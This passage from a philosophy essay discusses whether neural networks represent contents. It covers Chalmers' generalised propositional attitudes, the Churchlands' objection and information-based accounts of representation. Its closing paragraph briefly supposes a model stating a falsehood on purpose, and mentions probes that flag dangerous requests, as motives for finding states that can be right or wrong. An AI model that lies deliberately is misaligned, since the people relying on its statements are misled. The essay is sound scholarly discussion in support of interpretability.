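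The Churchlands raise a different objection. They regard belief and desire as crude categories even for people, so networks may need categories of their own. Chalmers accepts that we might have to abandon the familiar terms, and proposes "generalised propositional attitudes", which need not belong to a mind or have contents shaped like sentences. A map-like state counts if it can be accurate or inaccurate. A thermostat that registers 60 degrees and has a target of 70 also has such attitudes.

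This avoids disputes about machine minds, but if a thermostat qualifies, the AND unit in the car presumably does too, and we learn little about a network by saying that it has such attitudes. The informative questions are which contents its states have, how widely it uses them and what would count as an error. Harding tries to make those questions testable, as do Herrmann and Levinstein.

Researchers could also explain a network entirely by its algorithm, without referring to contents. Chalmers agrees that such an explanation would often predict behaviour better, but argues that it would be hard for people to follow and would miss patterns shared by systems with different algorithms. Assigning contents is also difficult because many philosophers hold that contents depend partly on a system's surroundings, as the two identical AND units connected to a car and a lamp suggest. Chalmers replies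 that researchers can include facts about the environment or settle for descriptions that depend only on the system's internal states.

The loosest approach treats any state that carries information about something as representing it. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that information alone gives no grounds for calling a state wrong. Someone who puts on prism glasses may reach to the left for an object on the right, even though the state of their visual system carries as much information about the object as before. Information also doesn't pick out one content, because a state that correlates with a bridge also correlates with water, traffic and the word "bridge". *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) likewise holds that a state can carry a lot of information about something without representing it, if nothing in the system uses the state for what it is about.

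For some purposes, a direction only needs to correlate with a property. A company that wants to flag dangerous requests needs a probe that predicts danger reliably, whether or not the direction means "this is dangerous". But someone who wants to know whether a model stated a falsehood by mistake or on purpose needs to find a state in the model that can itself be right or wrong, and some evidence that the model relied on it.
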